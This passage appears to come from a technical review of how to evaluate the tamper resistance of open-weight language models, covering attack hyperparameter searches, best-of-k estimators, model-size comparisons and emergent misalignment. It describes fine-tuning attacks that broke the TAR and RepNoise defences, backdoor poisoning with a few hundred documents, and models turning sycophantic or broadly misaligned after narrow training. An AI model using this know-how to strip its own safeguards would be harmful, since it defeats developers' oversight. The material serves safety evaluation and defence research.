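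A high score can come from luck in testing or in training, and the two need different treatment. If the attacked model happened to give more harmful answers than usual during the test, the score is too high, and retesting the same model on new prompts will correct it. If a lucky seed made the training unusually effective, the model really is that harmful, and an attacker can keep using it. The score is then right for that model but too high for the configuration, which will usually produce a less harmful model with another seed.

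To estimate what the winning configuration typically achieves, the evaluator should train it again with fresh seeds and test the new models on prompts that were not used in the search. The TamperBench protocol does not include this step. This doesn't undermine its main finding, because an excess of 0.09 is small compared with the rise that the attacks caused in most models. Comparisons between models are also fairly safe when the searches were equal, because similar biases largely cancel. But a gap of 0.02 between two attacks on a single model could easily result from selection and noise.

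Fresh seeds introduce a smaller error in the opposite direction, an underestimate. A noisy search may pick the second-best configuration, and even an accurate estimate for that configuration is too low for the best one. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) shows that no estimator of the best option's true average is unbiased in general. It argues for estimators that don't overestimate on average when the goal is to show that a tuned method beats a baseline.

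Whether it is safer to underestimate or overestimate an attack's strength depends on the claim. To show that a model can be broken, an evaluator should rely on the re-run, because an underestimate that still crosses the threshold is convincing. An underestimate isn't enough to support a claim that a model resists attack, so in that case the evaluator should also report the original maximum, and investigate if the two results differ much.

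### Averages that hide the attack that works

Averaging over different attacks can hide a complete failure of the defence. Tamirisa and colleagues first reported an average over 28 attacks on TAR, including the two LoRA attacks that broke it. Even if two of 28 attacks raise accuracy from 25% to 70.5%, the average rises by only about 3 points. Qi and colleagues also point out that 20 of the 28 attacks were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same biology data with different hyperparameters. The average therefore counts one success for the defence many times.

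The revised paper gives a score for each of 26 attacks, so a reader can see what the average leaves out. TAR's average is 35.2%. The median is about 25%, no better than guessing, and the highest score is 68%, close to the unprotected model's 70.5%. Six attacks scored above 50%:

| Attacks that scored above 50% against TAR | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| LoRA, two learning rates | 68% and 62% |
| AdamW at 2 × 10⁻⁶, with and without warm-up | 61% and 60% |
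| AdamW with a schedule that repeatedly restarts the learning rate | 53% and 52% |

Even these figures average three seeds, so the best single run was probably higher.

The average also depends on how many similar attacks the evaluator includes. Adding 26 more attacks that score 25% would lower TAR's average from 35.2% to 30.1% without making the model any safer. Giving each type of attack equal weight raises the average to about 43% under one reasonable grouping into seven types: ordinary AdamW runs, low learning rates, restarting schedules, LoRA, and the three other optimizers. Unlike these averages, the maximum shows that a common, low-compute attack restores nearly all the lost accuracy.

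How developers choose their test attacks can also favour the defence. Tamirisa and colleagues added some attacks to their list because those attacks had broken intermediate versions of TAR. One of them mixed training on harmless and hazardous text, and the team then included a short version of it in TAR's own training. This is a sensible way to improve a defence, but a list that guided the design is not an independent test, because the final version was designed to do well on it. An independent test needs new attacks, preferably from another team.

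Between the two versions, the claimed number of steps fell from 5,000 to hundreds. The default attack also went from 1,000 steps to 500, yet average accuracy after the attacks rose from 31.3% to 35.2%. The list of attacks and the handling of seeds both changed, so the rise can't be attributed to one cause, but it does show that the step count is a poor measure of an attack's strength.

### Comparing searches of different lengths

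Two teams will rarely run the same number of trials. If one reports the best of 10 and the other the best of 40, the second has an advantage even if their models are identical. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposed reporting the expected best score for each number of trials instead of a single best score. The method was proposed for ordinary machine learning, but it also works for attacks.

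Suppose that an evaluator has run *N* random trials and sorted their scores from lowest, *s*₁, to highest, *s*_N. The estimate treats these scores as the full range of possible results. The chance that *k* new draws are all at or below *s*ⱼ is then (*j*/*N*)ᵏ, so the expected best of *k* is the sum over all *j* of

*s*ⱼ × [(*j*/*N*)ᵏ − ((*j* − 1)/*N*)ᵏ]

This needs no extra training, because it reuses trials that the evaluator has already run.

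Dodge and colleagues tested the method on two text classifiers, a simple logistic regression model and a neural network, with 50 random trials each. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for searches of up to about 10 trials, and the network did better in longer searches. Reporting only the best of the 50 trials would have made the network look like the better choice for everyone, including people who could run only five trials.

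The same reversal could happen with attacks. In this invented example, both models score 0.30 after a failed trial. Half the trials on model A reach 0.60, and none scores higher. On model B, only one trial in 20 succeeds, but it reaches 0.90.

| Trials | 1 | 5 | 10 | 14 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best score, model A | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Expected best score, model B | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.82 |

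Model B is safer against attackers who run up to 13 trials and less safe against those who run 14 or more. An evaluator who stopped at 10 trials would therefore wrongly rank Model B as safer against the more persistent attackers.

A trial that fails the utility constraint still has to count in the calculation, because it used part of the attacker's budget and dropping it would make the search look shorter than it was. The evaluator can give it the unattacked model's score, since the attacker still has that model.

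The original formula errs on the low side. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved this and gave an unbiased alternative, which averages the maximum over every possible subset of *k* different trials. The score *s*ⱼ then gets the weight

C(*j* − 1, *k* − 1) / C(*N*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. For five invented scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the two formulas give:

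| Best of | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original formula | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Unbiased formula | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

In safety work, a low estimate makes the model look more resistant than it is. But at *k* = *N* the unbiased formula returns the highest observed score, so its estimate varies a lot from one search to the next. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) compared the two formulas and a third in simulations. It recommends the original formula, which had the lowest average squared error and led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which of two models was better. The formulas differ most when *k* is close to *N*, so an evaluator who wants to report the best of 10 can avoid most of the problem by running 40 or 50 trials.

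Uncertainty is harder to estimate. A common method, the bootstrap, resamples the observed scores many times to measure how much the result varies. Tang and colleagues found that 95% bootstrap intervals for the best score in 20 trials, computed from 50 trials, contained the true value only about 70% of the time. The resampled data can never include a score above the highest one observed, which is a serious flaw when estimating the worst case. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) provides confidence bands that have the stated coverage without assuming a particular distribution, along with software to compute them. It also favours plotting the median best score instead of the mean.

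All these methods assume independent trials, as in random search. TamperBench's trials aren't independent, because Optuna chooses each configuration based on earlier results. The 40 trials in such a search will include more good configurations than random draws would, so the formulas would make short searches look more effective than they are. An evaluator who wants a valid curve can use random search, though the best attack it finds will be somewhat weaker. They can also repeat the whole Bayesian search several times and plot the best score so far after each trial, but this takes much more compute.

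### Whether worst-case search overstates ordinary attackers

Few people who fine-tune a model run 40 trials. Many copy the settings from a tutorial and train once, so a worst-case score may seem to apply to very few real attackers.

This objection is weaker for open weights because only one person has to do the search. That person can publish the winning configuration or the attacked model itself, so everyone else can skip the search. The search is also cheap. If the examples averaged 500 tokens (an assumed figure), training an 8-billion-parameter model on 213,000 of them would take about 13 processor-hours, or about $40 at an illustrative $3 an hour, plus the cost of testing. Qi and colleagues add that where misuse could cause critical harm, failing to stop a determined adversary means failing to prevent the harm. A safeguard that stops only people who try once may still be useful, but its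 developer should claim only that it stops those people.

The objection is stronger for hosted customers and careless users. For a hosted customer, the evaluator should search only the settings that the provider exposes, with a realistic number of attempts. For careless users, a worst case makes little sense. TamperBench nevertheless chose the most harmful of 40 trials for its benign attacks too. This makes them a proper control for the malicious attacks, because both had the same chance of scoring high by luck. But the resulting scores overestimate how much damage people do by accident, and the median over sensible configurations would be a better estimate.

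A best-of-*k* curve covers both the casual attacker, near *k* = 1, and the persistent one, at larger *k*. A casual attacker who copies a tutorial's default settings may do better than the curve shows at *k* = 1, because those settings have usually worked for somebody. A single random draw from TamperBench's range may have a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which would barely change many models, or 10⁻³, which could wreck them.

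A 40-trial search can also understate what a skilled attacker would do. TamperBench's main searches did not include a warm-up, so extra trials would not have included the stabilised attack that Qi and colleagues designed after studying TAR's loss curves. They recommend testing any claim of robustness with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. An evaluator with 40 trials might do better to run 30, study why they failed, and then design the last ten.

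## Comparing models of different families and sizes

An evaluator can compare models once each has had an equally thorough attack search. The models will still differ in how fast they learn, how much compute each example takes, and how far a learned behaviour spreads to other subjects. A fair comparison holds some quantity equal across models, and the choice of quantity can determine which model looks more fragile.

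### Three things to hold equal

| Held equal | What the evaluator compares | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Examples, with each model's best settings | How far behaviour changed | Good data is the attacker's main constraint, and the searches were equally good |
| Compute | How far behaviour changed | Compute is the attacker's main constraint |
| In-domain learning | The out-of-domain rate | The same in-domain rate means the same thing for both models |

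Comparing models fine-tuned on the same number of examples is suitable when the attacker has little good data. Few published comparisons first search for each model's best settings. Schreiber and Goldstein, for example, fine-tuned 12 open models on the same 5,400 examples of insecure code but set each learning rate by a scaling rule instead of a search.

At equal compute, a larger model trains on fewer examples, because compute per token grows with the number of parameters. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their weights, so their compute depends on the parameters used per token, not the total. DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token, so an example takes about an eighteenth of the compute that the total parameter count suggests.

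Which of two models is harder to change can depend on whether they are compared at equal numbers of examples or at equal compute. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) measured a defender's budget, the compute needed to correct a model's risky stated dispositions by fine-tuning. Across Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, this compute grew roughly as N^0.48, where N is the number of parameters, so a 144-fold increase in N raised it about 11-fold. If compute is proportional to parameters times examples, the number of examples needed falls to about a thirteenth over the same range, which makes the largest model harder to change when compute is limited but easier when data is limited. The trend was steeper among the larger models, where the exponent approached 1, the value at which the number of examples needed would stop falling with model size.

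Neither comparison distinguishes a model that learns quickly from one that generalizes broadly. Suppose that after fine-tuning on 200 examples of bad medical advice, model A gives bad medical advice 90% of the time and bad financial advice 40% of the time. For model B, the figures are 60% and 15%. Model A may be more prone to broad misbehaviour, or it may have learned more from the same data. To find out, the evaluator has to train B further, or stop A earlier, and compare the two at the same rate of bad medical advice.

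This comparison doesn't account for how much training each model needed, so a defence would get no credit for making harmful training ten times slower. Comparing models at equal in-domain learning can therefore help study their dispositions, but it can't replace the flip threshold as a measure of how much training an attacker needs.

### A line that links in-domain and out-of-domain rates

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a simple relationship that makes this comparison easier. They fine-tuned models to show a persona, meaning a consistent pattern of behaviour, in one domain and measured how often it appeared in others. The two rates approximately followed

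Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(p_in)

where p_in is the in-domain rate, p_out is the out-of-domain rate, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, is called the probit. It turns a rate into a number of standard deviations: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2.

One way to picture the formula is to imagine that the difficulty of drawing out the bad behaviour varies across prompts along a bell curve. Training moves a cut-off along the curve, and the model misbehaves on every prompt below it. If the cut-off in a second domain moves by a fixed fraction of its movement in the first, the probits of the two rates lie on a straight line. The slope β is that fraction, and the intercept α sets the out-of-domain rate when the in-domain rate is 50%.

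With illustrative values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.8, the line gives:

| In-domain rate | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain probit | −1.28 | 0 | 1.28 | 2.33 |
| Out-of-domain probit | −1.53 | −0.50 | 0.53 | 1.36 |
| Out-of-domain rate | 6% | 31% | 70% | 91% |

The last two columns show why raw rates can mislead. The in-domain rate rises by 9 percentage points, from 90% to 99%, while the out-of-domain rate rises by 21. An evaluator who treated 90% and 99% as about the same amount of learning would see a large difference in generalization, even though the line fully explains that difference.

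The line also helps separate two parts of an out-of-domain flip threshold: the in-domain rate a model must reach before it flips, and the number of examples it needs to get there. With these values, the out-of-domain rate reaches 50% when the in-domain rate reaches 73%. If two models share the line and one needs 100 examples to reach 73% while the other needs 400, the difference between their thresholds comes entirely from learning speed. If a third model has the same intercept but a slope of 0.2, its in-domain rate must reach 99.4% before its out-of-domain rate reaches 50%, so it may never flip out of domain, however fast it learns.

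### What moved models along the line

Mukherjee and colleagues trained five models: Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Falcon Mamba-7B, which has a different architecture from the others. For an unsafe persona, they trained the models on dangerous advice about medicine or extreme sports and also tested them on cooking, cybersecurity, home repairs and social advice. For a sycophantic persona, which agrees with whatever the user believes, they trained the models on legal or medical questions. The baseline runs used 2,048 examples, and learning rates ranged from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻². They excluded any test in which at least a quarter of the answers were incoherent.

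For each pair of domains, a single line fitted the data from all five models well. R², the share of the variation the line accounts for, was at least 0.9 for all 14 pairs in the main comparison. It was 0.97 from medical advice to home repairs.

Changing the learning rate, weight decay or training length mostly moved a model along its line. These changes reduced misbehaviour outside the training domain mainly by weakening what the model learned within it. For Qwen2.5-14B trained on medical advice, the slopes for LoRA at ranks from 1 to 256 and for full fine-tuning differed by at most 0.13.

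Rank probably matters less when an attacker trains directly on the behaviour they want, as is usual in safety evaluations. Every training example in this experiment displays the persona, so a model with many adjustable weights can't fit the data without learning the persona. The result seems to clash with the subliminal-learning experiments described earlier, in which low-rank adapters passed on a preference for cats and full fine-tuning hardly did, but those students trained on number sequences that never displayed the preference.

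The choice of layers did change the slope for unsafe behaviour. From medical advice to home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when the team trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. To check this without fitted lines, they paired runs whose in-domain rates differed by no more than 2 percentage points. Training the last layers lowered the out-of-domain rate by a median of 2 points over all the comparisons, and by a median of 28 points where both in-domain rates were at least 50%. An evaluator who trains every layer of a small model but only the last few layers of a large one, perhaps to save memory, could therefore mistake an effect of layer choice for an effect of model size.

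For sycophancy, the rate outside the training domain was about the same as the rate within it, whichever layers the team trained.

### How well the line predicts a new model

A line fitted to five models may still predict a sixth badly. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by fitting the line to four models and predicting the fifth. For unsafe behaviour, the median R² fell to 0.67, and in 7 of 50 tests it was negative, meaning the line predicted worse than the held-out model's own average would have. For sycophancy, the median was 0.94.

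The typical error, however, was almost the same for unsafe behaviour (10.1 percentage points) and sycophancy (9.9). R² depends on how much the rates vary, so it can be low when a model's out-of-domain rate hardly changes. An error of 10 points is small enough to distinguish a model that misbehaves on 20% of other questions from one that misbehaves on 70%, but too large to rank two models at 40% and 50%.

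OLMo-3-7B was the clearest exception. From extreme sports to medical advice, its slope was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other four models, so its out-of-domain behaviour barely changed as it learned more. A prediction for OLMo based on the other models would have overestimated how far strong in-domain learning spreads. For a new model, it is safer to fit a separate line to a few of its own runs and use the pooled line only as a first guess.

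The models also cover a narrow range of sizes. Four have 7 or 8 billion parameters and the largest has 14 billion, so the shared line is weak evidence about models with hundreds of billions. All the runs used the same seed, and the team varied the data-set size, batch size, weight decay and number of epochs only on the 14-billion-parameter model.

The choice of grader affects the rates more than the slope. When the team re-scored 547,156 answers with the rubric from the original study of emergent misalignment, 4.3% counted as misaligned, whereas 25.4% counted as unsafe under the team's own rubric. The re-scoring also lowered the highest in-domain rate from 98% to 25%. The slopes stayed between 0.56 and 0.70 with every grader, which suggests that slopes can be compared across studies more reliably than flip thresholds can.

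Matching models by their in-domain rate is only as precise as the measurement of that rate. On 256 prompts, the number used for the main training domains, a measured rate of 90% has a 95% interval of roughly 86% to 94%. On the illustrative line, that interval corresponds to out-of-domain rates from about 65% to 76%. The imprecision is worse near 0% and 100%, where one or two answers can change the probit a lot, so it is best to match models in the middle of the range.

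### GPT-4o at a reduced learning rate

Lowering the learning rate can apparently remove most broad misbehaviour while leaving in-domain learning almost intact, which should not happen if learning rate only moves a model along its line. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code at 0.03 times the default learning rate. Compared with the default, this removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance (here, writing insecure code).

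The illustrative line can show whether the two findings conflict. Suppose the default run produced insecure code 99% of the time. Keeping 97.7% of that performance would mean a rate of 96.7%. On the line, the out-of-domain rate would then fall from 91% to 83%, a reduction of about 9%, which is far less than 76.5%.

But GPT-4o's broad misalignment was rare to begin with. On the eight questions from the original study, 7.5% of its answers counted as misaligned after training on insecure code at the default rate. In this low range, the same movement in probits removes a much larger share of the misbehaviour. A cut of 76.5% would take 7.5% down to 1.8%, which is a fall of 0.67 in the probit. Whether an ordinary slope can produce that depends on the starting point in the training domain:

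| Assumed in-domain rate, default | In-domain rate, reduced | Fall in the in-domain probit | Slope needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96.7% | 0.48 | 1.4 |
| 99.9% | 97.6% | 1.11 | 0.6 |

A slope of 1.4 would be steeper than those Mukherjee and colleagues report for unsafe behaviour, while a slope of 0.6 would be quite normal. The conflict therefore depends on whether the default run wrote insecure code 99% or 99.9% of the time, which on 600 test prompts means about six secure answers or about one.

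The calculation is only a plausibility check. The 76.5% is based on average alignment scores, not a rate of misaligned answers, and the 97.7% may not correspond to a rate either. The starting point for the 76.5% is also uncertain. Schreiber and Goldstein say that the gap between the insecure and secure models shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56 on a ten-point scale, but their table of GPT-4o results gives scores of 77.0% and 90.4%, a gap of only 1.34 points on that scale. Shrinking from 1.34 to 0.56 would be a 58% reduction.

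So it remains unclear whether the line explains the result. A test would compare the reduced-rate model with a default-rate model trained on fewer examples to the same in-domain rate. If both were equally misaligned outside the domain, lowering the learning rate would have had the same effect as training less. OpenAI's service returned only the final model, so Schreiber and Goldstein could not look for such a match among checkpoints, but separate jobs on smaller data sets could provide one.

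For somebody fine-tuning a model for ordinary work, the practical advice still holds either way. Giving up 2.3% of task performance to avoid most of the misalignment is a good trade, even if the loss is large when measured in probits.

The training domain affects how much of the task a model can learn before it becomes misaligned. In their open-model experiments on insecure code, Schreiber and Goldstein found that models had learned 93% of the task on average at the last checkpoint before significant misalignment. With reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared after only 39% of the total fall in training loss. The two percentages measure progress differently, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Earlier misalignment with medical advice makes sense, though, because bad medical advice is much closer than bad code to questions about harming people.

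### Training loss as a measure of learning

Measuring an in-domain rate requires generating and grading answers, whereas every fine-tuning run already produces a training loss. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared the two measures in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by fine-tuning Qwen models and Microsoft's Phi-4 on various narrow data sets. In most cases, misalignment rose roughly logarithmically as the loss on the training domain fell.

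They then looked for an exception to the pattern. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate to try to reach a different solution. For every pair of runs in which one had both a lower loss and a better alignment score than the other, they recorded the difference in alignment. The largest difference shrank steadily as they tested the models on more answers, which is what measurement noise would produce. They found no schedule that gave clearly better alignment at an equal or lower loss.

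This agrees with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that the amount learned predicts the spread of the behaviour better than the training path does. However, it is a negative result from one model and one data set, and Zhang and colleagues used only LoRA.

Loss is convenient for matching checkpoints of the same model on the same data, but much less suitable for matching different models. Models split text into tokens differently, and a model that already predicts the style of the answers well has a lower loss before it learns any bad behaviour. Loss also becomes uninformative when it falls quickly and then levels off, as it did in some of the team's runs, because two checkpoints can then have nearly the same loss but behave differently.

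### Four results on model size

Findings on the effect of model size are mixed. Schreiber and Goldstein measured broad misalignment after a fixed amount of training on insecure code. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, counted how many planted documents are needed to create a backdoor. Hossain and colleagues searched for the most harmful usable version of each model, and Canale measured the effort needed to correct a model.

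| What the test measured | Parameters | What happened as size grew |
|---|---|---|
| Broad misalignment after 5,400 examples of insecure code | 4 to 671 billion | It increased (r = 0.67) |
| Poisoned documents needed for a backdoor | 0.6 to 13 billion | No clear change |
| Harmful answers after an attack search | 0.6 to 70 billion | They increased among the smallest models, then stayed high |
| Effort to correct risky stated dispositions | 0.5 to 72 billion | More compute, fewer examples |

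Across 13 models trained on insecure code, including GPT-4o at an estimated 200 billion parameters, the correlation between model size and misalignment score was 0.67, so size accounts for 45% of the variation in the scores. After training on reckless medical advice, the correlation was 0.90 across 12 models. Schreiber and Goldstein say that the insecure-code result depends on the models above 200 billion parameters. With so few of those, they can't separate the effect of size from that of model family, and misalignment could jump at a threshold instead of rising steadily with size.

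DeepSeek's base and chat models are the same size, so comparing them helps separate the effect of post-training from that of size. With one seed, the chat model showed no significant misalignment up to step 8 (1,024 examples), while the base model showed none up to step 36 (4,608 examples). This 4.5-fold gap strongly suggests that post-training matters too. However, the base model's scores were noisy, which may account for part of the gap because noise delays the detection of a change.

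Schreiber and Goldstein can't tell whether the larger models generalized more or just learned to write insecure code better. They measure task learning as a share of each model's final skill, so every model ends at 100% regardless of how much insecure code it writes. Reporting in-domain rates of insecure code on a common scale would allow the comparison.

Souly and colleagues trained models of four sizes from scratch, with three seeds for each configuration, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. The documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. 250 documents worked at every size and 100 did not. Larger models trained on proportionally more text, so 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's.

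The "near-constant" number of poisoned examples could still vary by a factor of up to 2.5 across model sizes, because the true threshold for each size lies somewhere between 100 and 250. The comparisons across sizes also come from pretraining. In their fine-tuning tests, Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data mixed in with the poison, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and again found that the absolute number of poisoned examples mattered most. That supports counting harmful examples instead of using percentages, but it doesn't show that larger models need the same number in fine-tuning. In Lelle's fine-tuning tests, a 7-billion-parameter model learned a backdoor from fewer poisoned examples than a 1.5-billion-parameter one.

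When Souly and colleagues packed more poisoned samples into each batch, the attack needed more of them in total to succeed. They suspect that the model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data. If so, two evaluators could find different example counts for the same model because they used different batch sizes.

A backdoor appears on inputs like those in the poisoned data, while emergent misalignment by definition appears on inputs outside the training domain. Both results could therefore be true, since models of all sizes might learn a planted behaviour from a similar number of examples while the behaviour spreads further in the largest ones. None of these studies tests that directly. Canale's review of published size trends covers seven categories of risk, and most of the comparisons it lists involve two to five sizes from one family. In one family of vision-language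 models, a form of sycophancy rose from 72% to 95% between 7 and 72 billion parameters, while a tendency to answer from the text and neglect the image fell from 28% to 5%.

### Small models that only look resistant

In Hossain and colleagues' TamperBench results, the smallest models had lower harmfulness scores after attack than larger ones. Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 on StrongREJECT across the malicious attacks, while Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84. Readers could take this to mean that small models resist tampering better.

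But the score combines refusal with the quality of the answers, and the two models refused about equally often, 12% and 10% of the time. If a refusal scores zero, that difference explains only about 0.02 of the 0.08 gap. The rest comes from the small model giving poor answers when it agreed to help.

The combined score is the right measure of how much harm the attacked model could do, but it is misleading about whether a disposition to refuse survived. Evaluators should use the refusal rate alone for that. A flip threshold based on the combined score would make small models look resistant because they never become capable enough to cross it.

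The same breakdown helps with comparisons between families. After attack, the post-trained Qwen3 models were less harmful than their base versions, while the instruction-tuned Llama 3 models were slightly more harmful than theirs. Both versions of Llama-3-8B refused 10% of the time, but the instruction-tuned version gave better answers. The post-trained Qwen3-4B also refused more often than its base version, 15% of the time against 9%. Post-training can therefore increase resistance in one family and reduce it in another, so a result from one family is a poor guide to another.

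### Unequal protocols for large and small models

Large models take more compute to attack, and evaluators often test them less thoroughly. In preliminary tests, Hossain and colleagues attacked Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct with 30 trials and 64 harmful examples, compared with 40 trials and 1,350 examples for the smaller models. The highest scores were:

| Attack | 8-billion-parameter model | Larger model |
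|---|---|---|
| Harmful data with LoRA, Qwen3 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Harmful data with LoRA, Llama 3 Instruct | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Competing objectives, Qwen3 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The ten missing trials hardly matter, since with an illustrative noise of 0.03 they would raise the best score by less than 0.01. The difference in data probably matters more, and it makes the larger models look safer than they would in a matched test. They still scored about as high as the smaller ones, so the conclusion that size gives no protection up to 70 billion parameters is fairly secure. The claim that Llama-3-70B is more fragile than Llama-3-8B is weaker, because the harmful examples came from different data sets and a more capable model writes more convincing answers.

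These scores also can't show whether large models need fewer examples. Each search measures how harmful the model became with a fixed data set, so a model that became harmful after 10 examples could get the same score as one that took 60. The simplest fix is to attack the small models again with the large models' protocol, which takes little compute, and then to repeat both attacks with different numbers of examples.

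Unequal numbers of seeds cause a similar problem. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, used five seeds for models of 7 to 20 billion parameters and one for their 70-billion-parameter models, because of the compute required. If σ is the standard deviation between runs, and is the same for both sizes, the difference between an average of five runs and a single run has a standard error of

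σ × √(1 + 1/5) ≈ 1.1σ

The gap between a small and a large model's results must exceed about twice the run-to-run spread before it counts as evidence. If the large model was run only once, the evaluator also has to assume that results vary as much for large models as for small ones.

### From a low threshold to a disposition

A low flip threshold is good evidence against a developer's claim that the old behaviour is durable, but weaker evidence that the model could already produce the new behaviour.

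To tell whether the old disposition was brittle or switchable, the evaluator needs the out-of-domain rate as well as the threshold, preferably at matched in-domain rates. Two models might both start giving bad medical advice after 50 examples, but one of them might also become deceptive about money, cooking and its own mistakes. A broad change that stays coherent over many prompts suggests that the model switched between two patterns it could already follow, while a narrow change suggests that one safeguard failed.

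A switchable model should also hold its new pattern steadily. Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, fine-tuned open models to misbehave in four ways, then applied seven kinds of consistency training, which pushes a model to agree with itself across different samples or phrasings. They expected this training to weaken misbehaviour that changes easily with the phrasing and to strengthen misbehaviour that is coherent and stable.

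Sycophancy usually got worse, and no method reduced it in more than 42% of runs. Emergent misalignment usually got weaker, and two of the methods reduced it in about three-quarters of runs. This fits Costa and Vicente's evidence that the character a model takes on in emergent misalignment can be unsteady, which is a reason to hesitate before calling such a model "switched". But the test isn't clean, because much of the weakening came from fine-tuning on the model's own answers, even when the method did nothing to select consistent ones.

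A threshold also depends on how a disposition got into the model. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B to show compassion for animals, one on about 3,000 documents such as institutional reports and the other on questions and answers. The document-trained model scored 77% on their test and the other scored 40%, but this advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated instructions. The documents supplied about 27 times as many relevant training tokens, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the format. But it shows that the same value can start at very different strengths in the same base model, so how long the advantage lasts reflects the training recipe as much as the model.

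A model that stays below the threshold may still have changed. Hostile system prompts brought out misalignment in the Qwen3-235B that Schreiber and Goldstein had stopped training early, while DeepSeek-V3.1, stopped early in the same way, stayed closer to its secure-code version. Under a prompt to be evil, 45% of the early-stopped DeepSeek model's answers were misaligned, compared with 36% for the secure-code version and 74% for the fully trained one. Under prompts that mentioned secure or insecure code, the secure-code version did worse than the early-stopped one. Both early-stopped models were on the safe side of the same threshold, and only the extra prompts revealed the difference between them.

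A model can behave well in every ordinary test before the attack and still have a low threshold, flipping after a few dozen examples. Among the models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested, those with better initial alignment scores lost more alignment after training on insecure code (r = −0.60). But initial alignment did not predict the gap between the insecure and secure versions (r = −0.15), so well-behaved models may just be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind.

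## Reporting a budget so that another evaluator can reproduce it

Two evaluators can use the same model, data, learning rate, batch size and number of steps and still run different attacks, because training software differs in ways that few papers report. When Qi and colleagues switched to Hugging Face's standard trainer, the RepNoise defense failed more consistently, and the defended model became as vulnerable as the undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat. The same switch made attacks on TAR stronger and more consistent.

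### What differed between the trainers

One difference was that the RepNoise code counted prompt and padding tokens toward the loss. It used the input tokens as labels, but Hugging Face's software ignores a token only if its label is −100.

Suppose an example has a 20-token prompt and an 80-token response, and the code pads it to 300 tokens to match the longest example in its batch. The response then makes up only 27% of the tokens in the loss. AdamW largely cancels a constant reduction in gradient size, but this share changes from batch to batch, and part of each update trains the model to predict prompts and padding. Each step may therefore teach less of the harmful behaviour than expected from the attack's settings.

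The choice of which tokens count toward the loss can't explain the TAR result, because Qi and colleagues counted every token except padding in that experiment, to match the original set-up. One possible cause is gradient clipping, which Hugging Face's trainer applies by default. Clipping would stop TAR's enormous early gradients from inflating AdamW's running averages.

The RepNoise comparison changed the trainer, but the new code also sampled the model's answers at a temperature of 0.9 instead of always picking the most likely token. This probably mattered little, since sampling barely changed the scores in Rosati and colleagues' own tests, but it shows how easily a comparison meant to test one change can include a second.

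Data sets can differ from their descriptions too. The TAR code loaded only 80% of one set of biology texts, or 6,046 examples, so an attack of 1,000 steps with batches of 64 went through each example more than ten times. O'Brien and colleagues' list of earlier attacks gives 50,000 unique examples for TAR, about eight times as many as those runs used. The source data for RepNoise repeated prompts several times, with different answers and conflicting safety labels. The RepNoise team selected examples by single labels, so some unsuitable ones may have entered the training, attack and test sets.

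Defences are also hard to reproduce. Hossain and colleagues rebuilt seven of them for TamperBench and had to change some published settings. They raised the learning rate for SDD from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ because the published rate had little effect, and cut training for CTRL from 50 epochs to 5 because the longer run made the model forget too much. RSN-Tune showed no benefit in their tests, even with its developers' own code. An evaluator who reports that a defence failed should therefore state whose implementation they attacked and whether it had reproduced any published result before the attack.

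### One defence, two verdicts

TamperTest and TamperBench seem to disagree about TAR. In TamperTest, Dahlgren and Muhamed ranked TAR last of eleven models on the tamper resistance integral, which multiplies safety by general capability throughout an attack. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues found that TAR lowered the worst-case harmfulness score by 0.12. But both teams found that TAR had lost much of its general ability.

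The difference comes mainly from how each benchmark counts that loss. TamperBench's utility limit starts from each model's own score, so anything TAR lost before the attack has no effect on its harmfulness result. TamperTest's product penalises the loss at every step. Applying a similar product to TamperBench's figures reverses the verdict:

| | Undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TAR |
|---|---|---|
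| Worst-case harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| MMLU-Pro before the attack | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| (1 − harmfulness) × MMLU-Pro | 0.054 | 0.043 |

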